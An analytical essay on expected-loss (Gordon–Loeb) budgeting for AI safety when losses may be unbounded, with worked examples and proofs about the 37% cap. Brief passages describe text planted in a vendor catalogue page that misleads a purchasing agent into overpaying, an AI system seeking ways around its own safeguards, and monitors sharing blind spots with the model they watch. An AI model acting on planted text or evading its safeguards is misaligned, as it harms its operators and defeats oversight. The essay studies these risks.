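# Does expected-loss budgeting for AI safety work when the possible loss has no upper limit?

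## The budgeting rule and the losses it was built for

Expected-loss budgeting is a way of deciding how much to spend on preventing a failure. A planner estimates how likely the failure is and how much money it would cost, then multiplies the two to get the expected loss. Safety spending reduces the expected loss by making the failure less likely. The best budget maximizes that reduction minus the amount spent. The Gordon–Loeb model, introduced in 2002, is a formal version of this reasoning for computer-security managers, and writers on artificial intelligence now borrow it.

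For AI, the arithmetic can produce very large budgets. The economist Charles Jones gives a simple example in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*. US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of economic output per person. This calculation requires a finite value for the loss. Some of the AI failures that worry people most, including human extinction, may not have one. It is unclear whether the method still gives usable advice in those cases, and much depends on what the calculation assumes about the loss.

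### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a firm with one set of information to protect, such as a customer list or a website. The firm loses an amount of money λ if someone breaches the information. An attack occurs with probability t and succeeds with probability v if the firm spends nothing more on security. In the model, the firm cannot influence t, so Gordon and Loeb combine it with λ as L = tλ. The expected loss before any new spending is then vL. An AI failure need not involve an attacker, so the AI examples below set t to 1, which makes L equal to λ.

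The firm chooses z, the amount it spends. The function S(z, v) gives the probability of failure that remains after spending z, starting from v. Gordon and Loeb place three conditions on it:

- A1: S(z, 0) = 0 for every z. A system that cannot fail stays that way whatever the firm spends.
- A2: S(0, v) = v. Spending nothing leaves the probability where it was.
- A3: for v between 0 and 1, S_z < 0 and S_zz > 0, and S approaches 0 as z grows without limit. Here S_z is the change in the failure probability per extra dollar, and S_zz is the change in S_z. More money always lowers the probability, each dollar does less than the one before, and enough money brings the probability as near to zero as the firm likes without ever reaching it.

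The rule depends mostly on A3. A3 implies that even the first dollar helps, which is more realistic for a firm adding to existing defenses than for one starting from nothing. It also implies that enough spending can make the failure arbitrarily unlikely. That is plausible for the theft of a customer list, but nobody knows whether it is true for advanced AI.

The net benefit of spending z is

[v − S(z, v)]L − z,

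the reduction in expected loss minus its cost. Under A3 this quantity rises, peaks and falls, and any positive best budget z* satisfies

−S_z(z*, v)L = 1.

The left side is the amount by which spending one more dollar cuts the expected loss, and the right side is that dollar. A firm should keep spending until the last dollar cuts the expected loss by exactly one dollar. If even the first dollar cuts it by less than that, the best budget is zero.

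Gordon and Loeb's later guide for practitioners, *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), written with Lei Zhou, applies the rule in steps of $1 million to an imaginary maker of household appliances. One of the firm's databases has a 60% chance of a breach that would cost $100 million, so the expected loss is $60 million. Spending z million dollars divides the chance of a breach by (1 + z)². The fourth million cuts the expected loss by $1.35 million, so it is worth spending. The fifth would cut it by only about $0.73 million, so the firm stops at four. The budget depends on how much of the expected loss the spending removes, so a large expected loss does not by itself justify a large budget.

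The best budget is also always less than the expected loss, vL, because safety spending can never save more than that. If spending z* is better than spending nothing, then [v − S(z*, v)]L − z* > 0, so z* < vL − S(z*, v)L < vL. This argument doesn't depend on the form of S, but it does require vL to be finite. If vL is infinite, every finite budget is below it, so the ceiling doesn't limit spending. For two families of S, Gordon and Loeb proved a much tighter cap of 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss, though later authors found functions for which that cap fails.

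### A worked example

Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of a failure that would cost $1 trillion. Then v = 0.1, L = $1 trillion and the expected loss is $100 billion. Let the chance of failure after spending z billion dollars on safety be S = v/(1 + 0.1z). The first $10 billion halves the chance of failure, the next halving takes another $20 billion, and the one after that another $40 billion. These figures are hypothetical. The formula for S meets Gordon and Loeb's three conditions and keeps the algebra short.

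With L written as 1,000 (in billions), the condition for the best budget becomes

10/(1 + 0.1z)² = 1,

so 1 + 0.1z is the square root of 10, and z* is about $21.6 billion.

| Spending | Remaining chance of failure | Remaining expected loss | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $100 billion | $0 |
| $10 billion | 5% | $50 billion | $40 billion |
| $21.6 billion | 3.2% | $31.6 billion | $46.8 billion |
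| $50 billion | 1.7% | $16.7 billion | $33.3 billion |
| $90 billion | 1% | $10 billion | $0 |

Under the model, the first dollar of safety spending cuts the expected loss by ten dollars, and the best budget stops where the return has fallen to one dollar. That budget leaves a 3.2% chance of a trillion-dollar failure. Lowering that chance to 1% would cost another $68.4 billion and cut the expected loss by only $21.6 billion.

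The best budget here is 21.6% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb show that this share never exceeds 25% for functions of this shape. With the numbers above, the share reaches 25% when the expected loss is $40 billion. The best budget is zero if the expected loss is $10 billion or less.

### The losses Gordon and Loeb excluded

Gordon and Loeb treat λ as a fixed amount that the firm estimates, and they assume it is finite and "less than some very large number, say M". They conclude that the model is not meant for protecting national or public assets, or for other circumstances in which a loss could be catastrophic. They never give M a value, so a reader has no test for whether the model covers a particular loss.

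Their reason is that the model assumes a risk-neutral firm, which compares investments only by their average return. Such a firm is indifferent between an investment with equal chances of gaining $200,000 or losing $100,000 and one with equal chances of gaining $40,000 or $60,000, since both average $50,000. In a footnote, Gordon and Loeb call this assumption unrealistic for a loss of M or more, because decision-makers would rather bear the average cost for certain than run the risk. In the worked example, a risk-neutral planner is indifferent between a certain bill of $100 billion and a 10% chance of a $1 trillion bill. An organization that could pay $100 billion but would not survive a $1 trillion bill has good reason to prefer the certain one.

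Gordon and Loeb state in a second footnote that the best level of spending would rise with the decision-maker's aversion to risk, but they don't derive this in the article. If they are right, the formula sets budgets too low for the losses they excluded. They also list as a limitation that there is no satisfactory procedure for working out the size of a huge loss, particularly where public assets are at stake.

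The economist Scott Farrow takes a similar view of large losses in *Integrating Cyber Losses into the Standard Microeconomics of the Consumer and Firm*. He calls the model's loss "sparsely defined" and traces the many ways a breach can cost consumers, firms and governments money. Where a loss is large enough to be a serious gamble, he suggests replacing expected value with expected utility, which values each outcome by how much it matters to the person bearing it rather than by its dollar amount. This fixes the assumption about risk, but it still requires a loss that someone can describe and value.

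Popular accounts of the model tend to omit its exclusion of catastrophic losses. *Investing in Cybersecurity* warns about the difficulty of valuing information and estimating probabilities, and about considerations that are hard to quantify, but not about catastrophes. Its imaginary firm faces losses of $20 million to $100 million, so the omission does no harm there. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) introduces the loss only as a positive constant. According to the security website Active Cyber (2026), the 2002 article has more than 2,100 citations, with more in 2025 than in any earlier year. The site gives the 37% figure as a general benchmark, also without mentioning the exclusion. Someone who learned the model from these sources would have little reason to think it excluded a trillion-dollar failure.

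### The rule in work on AI

Some applications of the rule to AI stay close to the setting Gordon and Loeb had in mind, a firm's losses from breaches. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm that deploys AI and pays for defenses against breaches. The best defensive spending per unit of AI deployed is √(λθ) − 1, where λ is the size of the breach loss and θ is the capability of the AI. When λθ is 1 or less, the best spending is zero. The square root comes from the same kind of diminishing returns as in the worked example. A more capable system calls for more defense in the same way that a larger potential loss does.

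A textbook from October 2026 goes further. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, deal with AI agents, systems that place orders, send messages or move money without a person approving each step. They write the expected harm from an agent's action as a product of four factors:

P(failure) × exposure × action authority × propagation.

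Exposure is the value at risk, authority is what the agent may change without a human, and propagation is the number of further steps the error passes through before someone catches it. The paper presents this formula as conceptual and says nobody has calibrated it. It then applies Gordon and Loeb's result to conclude that the budget for human review, automatic cut-offs and record-keeping should not exceed a third of the expected harm summed over the agent's actions, and that a program that spends more is "over-insuring".

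The cap suits the case that opens that part of the book. A manufacturer's purchasing agent may spend up to 50,000 rupees on an order. Text planted in a vendor's catalogue page misleads the agent into overpaying by 20% on forty orders before the monthly review. The orders total at most two million rupees, so the loss is easy to bound, and a firm can reasonably treat it as one cost among others.

Directly after stating the cap, Darapaneni and colleagues list three gaps in their analysis. Nobody has measured the harm per unreviewed action or how far errors spread in a real deployment. The analysis leaves out the benefits that some of an agent's actions bring to outsiders. It also assumes a single organization, although an agent may act across several. None of these gaps concerns the size of the loss, and no exception for catastrophes appears beside the cap. Yet the book also covers elections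 and health systems, and one of its exercises is set in a city of twelve million people where an agent issues penalties and suspends transit passes without human review. These look much like the public assets that Gordon and Loeb set aside. The four-factor formula also puts no limit on propagation. The omission hardly matters for an ordinary office agent, but a reader could apply the one-third cap to a system whose failure would be a national emergency, and the discussion of the cap contains no advice against doing so.

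*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) models two risk-neutral states competing to be the first to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. Tan describes the downside as including "unbounded systemic ruin", but enters it in the equations as one amount of money, D, defined as "the monetized disutility of this unbounded downside scenario". Tan solves for a deployment date and Gordon and Loeb for a budget, but both models multiply a probability by a loss. Safety research lowers the probability of ruin, much as z lowers S in Gordon and Loeb's model, except that the states give up time for it instead of money.

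Let π be the probability that the AGI is safe, V its value, I the cost of developing it and D the loss if it causes a disaster, and suppose the winner takes everything. The state that deploys first has an expected payoff of πV − (1 − π)D − I. The other state's is −(1 − π)D, since the disaster strikes both. Subtracting one from the other removes D, and from this Tan concludes that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the race to be first. This subtraction works only if D is finite. If D is infinite, both payoffs are minus infinity and the difference between them is undefined. The formulas for when each side deploys need D to be a number, but the idea behind the result, that a disaster both sides suffer equally gives neither a reason to hold back, may not.

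Tan's May 2026 revision, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, partly acknowledges this. It proposes making whoever deploys an unsafe AGI privately liable for 2D, enough to make a developer weigh the harm to both sides. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much collateral, and recommends the scheme mainly for severe but survivable accidents, in which D "may be significant but remains finite". A few pages later he describes the worst case of early deployment as global ruin, "unbounded and infinite D". D is therefore a sum of money in the algebra but a loss that no sum could match in the discussion. The model also assumes risk-neutral players, which Gordon and Loeb thought unrealistic for just this kind of loss.

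### Five meanings of "no finite bound"

Phrases like "unbounded loss" cover at least five different situations, and the expected-loss calculation has a different problem in each.

The mildest case is a huge but known loss. The formula will return a budget whether the loss is $1 trillion or $1,000 trillion. The weak point is the assumption of risk neutrality, as Gordon and Loeb said. Raising the money may also be impossible. Extinction is a loss of this kind if one counts only the people now alive and puts a price on each life.

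A loss can also have no upper limit but a finite average. In a Pareto distribution, for example, the chance of a loss above x is proportional to x raised to a negative power. The size of that power is the tail index, and a lower index means that extreme losses are more common. If the smallest loss is $1 billion and the index is 2, one loss in a hundred exceeds $10 billion and one in ten thousand exceeds $100 billion, but the average is only $2 billion. A risk-neutral planner can use that average as L, and Gordon and Loeb's algebra still holds as long as spending changes only the chance of a failure and not its severity.

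At an index of 1 or below, the average loss is infinite, even though every individual loss is finite. If the smallest loss is still $1 billion, the index is 0.7, and every loss above $1 trillion is counted as exactly $1 trillion, the average is about $24 billion. With a cutoff of $1,000 trillion, the average is about $208 billion. It keeps rising as the cutoff rises, so the choice of cutoff in effect determines the answer.

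Some real losses may have an infinite mean. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) cites estimates that put the index for cyber losses between 0.6 and 0.7, low enough to make the mean infinite, which is a problem for a budgeting model designed for cybersecurity. The paper also notes that nobody can be sure a real dataset comes from such a distribution. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) warns that many familiar results about averages fail or reverse when the mean is infinite, and advises great caution with standard methods whenever it might be.

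Data can also suggest an infinite average when the true average must be finite. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb found this with pandemic deaths in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020). The historical record looks like a sample from a distribution with an infinite mean, but no disease can kill more people than are alive, which was 7.7 billion in 2020. After adding that limit to the model, they could compute a finite average for the tail. A physical limit like this makes the possible loss bounded, though still very large, and the average may depend heavily on where the limit lies.

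Treating one outcome as infinitely bad is different from saying that a loss has an infinite mean. *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, a report on risks with "infinite impact", lists AI alongside nuclear war, major asteroid impacts and global pandemics. If an outcome is infinitely bad, any positive probability of it makes the expected loss infinite, and cutting that probability from 10% to 1% doesn't change the expected loss. A loss can also have an infinite mean when every possible loss is finite, if extreme losses are frequent enough. Past losses provide evidence about that frequency, but they can't show that extinction is infinitely bad, because that is a value judgment.

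Finally, some losses, not necessarily large ones, cannot be measured in money. The net-benefit formula subtracts spending from avoided loss, so both must be in the same unit, and Gordon and Loeb use dollars. A wrongful arrest or a discredited election may have no agreed price, whatever its scale. In that case vL is missing rather than infinite. Jones's $10 million per life and Tan's "monetized disutility" are attempts to supply the missing value, and people can dispute either one without thinking the true value is infinite. Treating the missing value as infinite is a much stronger claim, because it makes the harm outweigh every loss that has a price.

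## How the returns to safety spending set the budget

In the worked example, the best budget was 21.6% of the expected loss, a share that came from the form assumed for S. Under other assumptions, an expected loss of $100 billion can justify a budget of zero or nearly $100 billion. The 37% cap also depends on S, so anyone who applies it to AI needs some idea of how spending affects the chance of failure.

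### The 1/e rule and its proof

Gordon and Loeb proved the cap for two families of S. The first is

S(z, v) = v/(αz + 1)^β, with α > 0 and β ≥ 1,

and the second is

S(z, v) = v^(αz + 1), with α > 0.

Larger values of α and β mean that each dollar achieves more. In both families the best budget is at most vL/e, or about 36.8% of the expected loss.

The first family usually stays well below that. For a given β, the largest possible ratio of z* to vL is (β/(β + 1))^(β + 1). This is 25% for β = 1, the value in the worked example, and about 30% for β = 2. It approaches 1/e only as β becomes very large.

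In the second family, each dollar removes a fixed percentage of whatever probability remains, so S falls exponentially, and the best budget can reach the cap. But that percentage shrinks toward zero as v approaches 1, so very vulnerable systems are extremely expensive to protect. With L = $400,000 and α = 0.00001, Gordon and Loeb find that a firm should spend nothing if v is below about 10% or above about 70%. For the high end, they have in mind secrets that leak through many channels at once, such as a firm's plan to sell one of its business units. A planner who used this function for AI would spend nothing on the most dangerous systems. Willemson, in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, objects that at v = 1 the function stays at 1 whatever the firm spends, and argues that a function of this form can't describe a real threat.

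Gordon and Loeb left open whether the cap holds for every S that meets their three conditions. It doesn't, but Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, proved that it holds whenever S never rises with spending and is log-convex, meaning that its logarithm is a convex function of z. This class is much wider than the original two families. Log-convexity means that each extra dollar cuts the remaining probability by a proportion that never grows. If one dollar removes 1% of the remaining risk, a later dollar can remove at most 1% of what is then left. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, point out that the mathematician Yuliy Baryshnikov proved the same result independently.

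To follow Lelarge's proof, let R = S(z*, v)L be the expected loss that remains at the best budget z*, and suppose that z* is above zero.

1. At the best budget, one more dollar cuts the expected loss by one dollar, which is a fraction 1/R of what remains. The logarithm of the expected loss, ln(S(z, v)L), therefore has slope −1/R at z*.
2. A convex curve never drops below its tangent. Extending the tangent at z* back to z = 0, where the expected loss is vL, gives ln(vL) ≥ ln R + z*/R.
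3. Taking exponentials gives vL ≥ R·e^(z*/R).
4. Let w = z*/R. Dividing z* by each side of the previous line gives z*/(vL) ≤ w·e^(−w).
5. The expression w·e^(−w) is largest at w = 1, where it equals 1/e. So z* ≤ vL/e.

The last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by only about a dollar. Because S is log-convex, each earlier dollar reduced the expected loss by at least as large a proportion, so the expected loss must have started out much larger than the budget. The budget reaches the cap only if S falls exponentially all the way to z* and the amount spent equals the expected loss that remains.

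Lelarge extends the proof to functions with corners. The proof also doesn't use Gordon and Loeb's assumption that enough spending brings the probability as near to zero as the firm likes. That helps with AI, where the assumption may be false. If some risk remains whatever anyone spends, S levels off at a floor above zero, but adding a positive constant to a log-convex function leaves it log-convex. The proof still needs vL to be finite, because step 4 divides by it.

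Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues (2021), in *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction*, call log-convexity a necessary condition for the 37% result, but Lelarge's theorem shows only that it is sufficient. The argument compares the expected loss at two levels of spending, zero and z*, so S can fail to be log-convex at other levels without pushing the budget over the cap.

### Independent layers of defense

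Lelarge also gives a reason to expect log-convexity. Suppose a planner can choose among several protections, each of which has its own cost and multiplies the chance of failure by a fixed factor, whatever else is in place. For example, a filter that stops half of all attacks also stops half of those that get past the firewall. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add. The planner does best by starting with the protection that lowers the logarithm of the chance of failure most per dollar, then the next best. The proportional cut per dollar therefore shrinks as spending rises, so S is log-convex.

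For example, suppose a planner again faces a 10% chance of a $1 trillion failure and can buy three independent safeguards. The first costs $5 billion and halves the chance of failure. The second also halves it but costs $10 billion, and the third costs $10 billion and cuts it by a fifth. Bought in that order, they reduce the expected loss by $50 billion, $25 billion and $5 billion. The planner should buy only the first two, which together cost $15 billion and leave a 2.5% chance of failure.

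This argument holds only if the protections work independently and the planner can buy a fraction of a protection. Lelarge assumes the second condition to get a smooth problem. If protections can only be bought whole, S is a step function and the budget can exceed the cap. Suppose the only safeguard on offer costs $90 billion and removes the failure completely, saving $100 billion of expected loss. The planner should buy it, so the budget is 90% of the expected loss.

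Gordon and Loeb acknowledge this problem, writing that their result depends critically on the firm already having some security in place, so that new spending has no fixed costs. A fixed cost of F raises the best budget by F/vL as a share of the expected loss, as long as spending is still worthwhile. If S is exponential and the budget is at the cap, a planner facing an expected loss of $100 billion spends $36.8 billion and gains $26.4 billion. Adding a fixed cost of $20 billion raises the budget to $56.8 billion and reduces the gain to $6.4 billion. An AI developer faces a fixed cost like this if it has to set up a new research program before it can reduce a risk at all.

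Log-convexity is a stronger requirement than ordinary diminishing returns. *Investing in Cybersecurity* argues that returns diminish because sensible managers choose the most beneficial measures first, which supports Gordon and Loeb's original conditions but doesn't establish log-convexity. Suppose three successive payments of $10 billion lower the chance of failure from 10% to 6%, then to 3%, then to 1%. Returns diminish, because each payment lowers the chance by fewer percentage points than the one before. Yet the payments remove 40%, 50% and 67% of the remaining risk. Log-convexity doesn't allow that proportion to grow, so Lelarge's theorem doesn't apply.

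### Functions that break the cap

The first counterexamples came from Kjell Hausken in 2006. As Krutilla and colleagues recount, Hausken tried logistic, linear and concave functions as well as convex ones, and found that spending can exceed 37% of the expected loss when S isn't convex. In the logistic case, the first dollars achieve little, the next ones achieve a lot, and the last ones achieve little again. Willemson gives Hausken's function as

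S(z, v) = v/(1 + γ(e^(φz) − 1)), with γ > 0 and φ > 0.

This example uses γ = 0.01 and φ = 0.1, with z in billions of dollars, and keeps the 10% chance of a $1 trillion failure. The first $20 billion lowers the chance of failure only to 9.4%, which isn't worth the money by itself. The best budget is $66.7 billion, or 67% of the expected loss, which lowers the chance of failure to about 1.1% for a net gain of $22 billion.

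The planner should spend nothing if the expected loss is below about $75 billion. Just above that point, the best budget jumps to about $63 billion, or 84% of the expected loss, and no amount between zero and $63 billion is ever the best budget.

If returns to safety spending are linear or increasing, the planner pays the full cost of removing the failure when that cost is less than the expected loss, and spends nothing when it is more. With linear returns, every dollar reduces the probability of failure by the same amount, so either all of them are worth spending or none are. Under this rule, the budget can be any share of the expected loss up to 100%.

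The logistic, linear and increasing-returns functions all break Gordon and Loeb's condition that each dollar does less than the one before. Hausken also found a function with diminishing returns that exceeds the cap, but it isn't smooth at one point, which Gordon and Loeb's conditions also rule out. The original question therefore remained open. Also in 2006, Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, set out to answer it with another function that has diminishing returns:

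S(z, v) = v(1 − z/b)^k for z < b, and 0 for z ≥ b.

Here b is the amount that removes the failure entirely, and k, which is greater than 1, governs how quickly returns diminish. When k is close to 1, S is almost a straight line from v down to zero. The condition for the best budget gives

z* = b(1 − (b/(kvL))^(1/(k − 1))).

The optimal budget z* is largest as a share of the expected loss when it equals b/k. That share is ((k − 1)/k)^(k − 1), which is just above 1/e (about 37%) for large k. As k falls, it rises to 50% at k = 2 and approaches 100% as k approaches 1.

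The table shows the largest budget that each function can justify for an expected loss of $100 billion, using the α or b that maximizes that budget.

| Function | Best budget | Expected loss that remains | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| v/(αz + 1) | $25.0 billion | $50.0 billion | $25.0 billion |
| Exponential | $36.8 billion | $36.8 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Willemson, k = 2 | $50.0 billion | $25.0 billion | $25.0 billion |
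| Willemson, k = 1.1 | $78.7 billion | $7.2 billion | $14.2 billion |
| Willemson, k = 1.01 | $95.5 billion | $0.9 billion | $3.6 billion |

Willemson's function doesn't quite meet Gordon and Loeb's conditions, because it reaches zero and stays there, while they require S to keep falling as spending rises. Willemson therefore cuts the function off somewhere between b/k and b and attaches a tail that falls smoothly toward zero without reaching it. The best budget, b/k, is below the cut, so it doesn't change.

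Willemson uses this device to show that budgets can reach nearly 50% under the original conditions. Higher budgets require k below 2, which makes the second derivative of S jump at z = b. Gordon and Loeb require that derivative to be continuous, so Willemson proposes relaxing that requirement and claims budgets near 100% only for the relaxed version.

The relaxation is unnecessary. The function is rough only at z = b, and the new tail replaces that point. Before the cut, S is smooth, falling and strictly convex for every k above 1. The tail can match its value, slope and curvature at the cut and then decline to zero, because the conditions don't fix how quickly the slope must flatten afterward. S is convex throughout, so no better budget can appear in the new tail. The replacement therefore works for every k above 1, and Gordon and Loeb's own conditions allow a budget arbitrarily close to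 the full expected loss.

These counterexamples change how the probability of loss falls with spending, but they all keep the loss finite. They show that 37% is not a general limit even for an ordinary data breach. They give no reason to think that expected-loss budgeting fails when losses are very large, but they don't show that it works there either.

A budget near 100% of the expected loss also yields little net gain, because the net gain can never exceed the expected loss minus the budget. At k = 1.01, the planner spends $95.5 billion for a net gain of $3.6 billion. Overestimating the expected loss by 4% would be enough to turn that gain into a loss. At k = 2, or with an exponential function, the net gain is about a quarter of the expected loss, which leaves far more room for error.

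Gordon and Loeb accept that the cap has exceptions. In *Investing in Cybersecurity*, they and Zhou cite Hausken and Willemson as proof that the 37% rule can fail when Lelarge's assumptions do not hold, but they still recommend it as a general guide. Maryland Smith Research's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026) describes a new paper in which the three apply the model to AI-driven cyberattacks and advise that budgets generally should not exceed 37% of the expected loss. "Generally" allows for exceptions, but a manager cannot recognize one without knowing something about S. The cap of one third that Darapaneni and colleagues set for AI agents has the same weakness.

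### A defender who faces an attacker

Gordon and Loeb treat the threat as fixed. Ebel and Mitra add an attacker who responds to the defender's spending. The defender first chooses how much to spend. The chance that a single attempt succeeds, s, is a decreasing, log-convex function of that spending. The attacker then chooses how many attempts to make, y, at a cost of c each, and gains G if at least one succeeds. The chance of a breach is 1 − (1 − s)^y.

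If the defender lowers s to 1 − e^(−c/G), even the first attempt costs more than its expected return, so the attacker gives up and the chance of a breach falls to zero. Ebel and Mitra call the spending needed to reach that point the price of deterrence. Because of the fall to zero, the chance of a breach after the attacker responds is not log-convex, even though s is, and the cap no longer follows from Lelarge's theorem.

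In one of their examples, the defender stands to lose $100,000, the attacker stands to gain the same amount, and each attempt costs $10,000. The defender's function belongs to Gordon and Loeb's second family, with α = 0.0001. Deterrence requires s to be about 9.5% or lower. The best policy is to spend enough to deter the attacker if v is below about 80% and to spend nothing if it is higher. At v = 79%, deterrence costs about $89,800, while an undefended system would face an expected loss of about $93,600 because the attacker would try more than once. The original Gordon–Loeb formula, with the same function and loss, gives a budget of only about $26,400.

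Ebel and Mitra conclude that a rational, risk-neutral defender may spend up to L. They explain in a footnote that the exact limit is L times the chance of a breach after the attacker responds to an undefended system, and that chance can be arbitrarily close to 1. So the best budget still doesn't exceed the expected loss, provided the planner includes the attacker's response when calculating that loss.

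This matters most for deliberate AI failures, such as the theft of an AI model or its use in a crime. There, a 37% cap could leave a developer paying for defenses that slow attackers down without deterring them. The economic model also assumes that attackers weigh costs and gains as a business would, which is doubtful for a terrorist group or a state. Accidents have no attacker to deter. An AI system that looks for ways around its own safeguards is harder to classify, because it would respond to defenses but might lose nothing if an attempt failed.

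### Which shape fits AI safety

Log-convexity is a reasonable assumption for a developer with several independent safeguards. The developer might train a model to refuse harmful requests, monitor the model's actions, and restrict what it can access. If each measure catches a fixed share of the failures that the others miss, Lelarge's argument applies directly. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* uses a function of this kind. If a firm deploys an amount A of AI and spends d on defense, the chance of a breach is A/(A + d). When A is fixed, this function has the same shape as the one in the worked example, so the best defensive budget never exceeds a quarter of the expected loss. The paper assumes this function and does not estimate it from data.

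Safeguards may also share weaknesses. A monitor built from the same model as the system it watches may have the same blind spots, and a failure that nobody foresaw may get past every layer at once. Suppose 30% of potential failures get past all the safeguards however much the developer spends, while the other 70% respond to spending as in the worked example. The best budget then falls from $21.6 billion to $16.5 billion, and the remaining chance of failure rises from 3.2% to 5.6%. The shared weakness acts as a floor, so S is still log-convex and the cap still holds. The rule gives a smaller budget for a system that stays more dangerous, because spending doesn't reduce the risk from the shared weakness.

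Total spending could exceed the 37% cap if the developer can pay to remove the shared weakness itself, for instance by building a monitor on entirely different principles. With these numbers, removing it would be worth up to $19.7 billion. The developer would then spend another $21.6 billion on ordinary safeguards, for a total of up to $41.3 billion.

Some safety work consists of repairs to unrelated problems, whose effects don't multiply as those of layers do. Suppose the 10% chance of failure comes from ten separate causes, each contributing one percentage point, and a complete fix for each costs $9 billion. Each fix cuts the expected loss by $10 billion, so the developer should spend $90 billion to fix all ten. Total risk then falls roughly in a straight line as spending rises, much like Willemson's function with k near 1. If the risk from each cause instead fell gradually with spending,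 in a log-convex way, the cap would hold for each cause and so for the total.

The logistic function may fit best for problems where partial progress brings little benefit. For example, a half-finished test of whether a model has the goals its developers intended, or only behaves as if it does, may be nearly useless. Hausken (2014), in *Returns to information security investment*, draws a similar contrast for computer security: modest spending deters most attackers when the breach probability is convex, but substantial spending is necessary when it is concave. In the extreme case, the probability doesn't change until spending reaches a threshold, then drops to zero.

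Thresholds are especially a problem for a planner who learns by trial and error. In the logistic example above, a developer who spent $20 billion would find that it had reduced expected loss by only $6 billion. The developer would therefore stop, even though spending $66.7 billion would have been a good investment.

### What the evidence shows

Little evidence exists about the shape of S, even in ordinary cybersecurity, where breaches are common. Willemson discusses a Japanese study of email viruses by Hideyuki Tanaka and Kanta Matsuura, which favored Gordon and Loeb's second family over the first, the only alternative it considered. Willemson points out that several different functions could produce the same measured effects. Krutilla and colleagues cite a later review by Farrow and Jules Szanton, which concluded that the form of S is an empirical question and that many plausible forms allow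 budgets above 37%.

A planner concerned with catastrophic AI failures has even less evidence, since there is no record of past catastrophes to fit a function to. Developers can measure smaller things, such as how often a model deceives its users before and after a round of safety work. A large drop would be good evidence that spending helps with that problem.

It would reveal very little about the shape of S for a catastrophic failure. A threshold is most likely where researchers can't yet define or measure the failure. There is also no established way to convert a lower rate of deception in tests into a lower chance of catastrophe. Improvements on several separate problems wouldn't show whether the remaining problems are independent or share a cause.

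Safety research may also become cheaper, for instance if AI systems do more of it. Each dollar would then lower S by more, but the best budget wouldn't always rise, because a developer may reach the same level of safety for less money.

A low level of risk today isn't evidence of high returns to safety spending either. An AI model may be unlikely to cause a catastrophe mainly because its capabilities are limited, in which case v itself would be low in the budgeting model. We then couldn't tell from the low risk how much safety spending had reduced it, or what the same spending would achieve for a more capable model.

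Even a precise measurement of how much safety spending reduces risk might not settle how large the budget should be. Suppose a developer somehow learned that the first $10 billion of safety spending would halve a 10% chance of a $1 trillion failure. Several functions relating spending to risk fit that fact equally well, and they lead to different budgets.

| Function that fits the measurement | Best budget | Remaining chance of failure |
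|---|---|---|
| v/(αz + 1), as in the worked example | $21.6 billion | 3.2% |
| The same form, with a floor at 3% | $12.7 billion | 4.7% |
| Exponential | $27.9 billion | 1.4% |
| Willemson, k = 2 | $28.3 billion | 0.3% |

The largest budget in the table is a little over twice the smallest, but the remaining chances of failure differ by a factor of about sixteen. A company that could survive the loss might be able to tolerate the uncertainty about the budget. If nobody could recover from the failure, the remaining chance of it matters at least as much as the budget, and that chance is still largely unknown after a single measurement of early returns.

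## What happens to the budget as the loss grows without limit

In the worked example, a failure costs $1 trillion and has a 10% chance of happening (v), which spending z billion dollars lowers to v/(1 + 0.1z). If only the loss changes, to $100 trillion, the best budget rises from $21.6 billion to $306 billion. For a loss of $10,000 trillion, which is many times the wealth of the world, the best budget is $3.15 trillion. That loss is 10,000 times the original, but the budget is only about 146 times the original. As a share of the expected loss, the budget falls from 21.6% to 3.1% and then to 0.3%.

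How fast the budget grows depends on S. The table adds an exponential function, v·exp(−0.1z), and Willemson's function, in which spending a finite sum b removes the failure entirely. The table uses b = $100 billion and k = 2.

| Loss | Expected loss | Budget with v/(1 + 0.1z) | Budget with exponential | Budget with Willemson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $100 billion | $21.6 billion | $23.0 billion | $50.0 billion |
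| $100 trillion | $10 trillion | $306 billion | $69.1 billion | $99.5 billion |
| $10,000 trillion | $1,000 trillion | $3.15 trillion | $115.1 billion | $99.995 billion |

With the first function, the budget grows roughly with the square root of the loss. The remaining expected loss is always $10 billion more than the budget, so it grows too. In the last row it is $3.16 trillion, even though the chance of failure has fallen to 0.03%. With the exponential function, each hundredfold increase in the loss adds $46 billion to the budget, and the remaining expected loss is always $10 billion. With Willemson's function, the budget approaches but never exceeds $100 billion, because that sum buys complete safety.

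These differences matter to a planner who can't say whether a failure would cost $1 trillion or $10,000 trillion. The budget for the larger loss is five times the budget for the smaller one if S is exponential, and 146 times with the first function.

Gordon and Loeb prove that the best budget always rises with the loss. Their condition for the best budget is −S_z = 1/L, and differentiating it gives

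dz*/dL = 1/(L²S_zz),

which is positive because returns diminish. Their conditions also imply that the budget has no ceiling. However much the planner has spent, another dollar still lowers the chance of failure slightly, and a large enough loss makes that dollar worth spending.

The falling share is just as general. The last dollar of the best budget cuts the expected loss by one dollar, and earlier dollars cut it by more. The second half of the budget therefore saves at least z*/2. It can't save more than the expected loss that remained after the first half, so z*/2 ≤ S(z*/2, v)L. Dividing by L/2 gives

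z*/L ≤ 2S(z*/2, v).

As the loss grows, z* grows too and the right side falls to zero. Willemson's examples of budgets near 100% of the expected loss are consistent with this, because they require the price of complete safety to be close to the expected loss. If that price stays fixed while the loss grows, the budget's share of the expected loss falls in those examples too.

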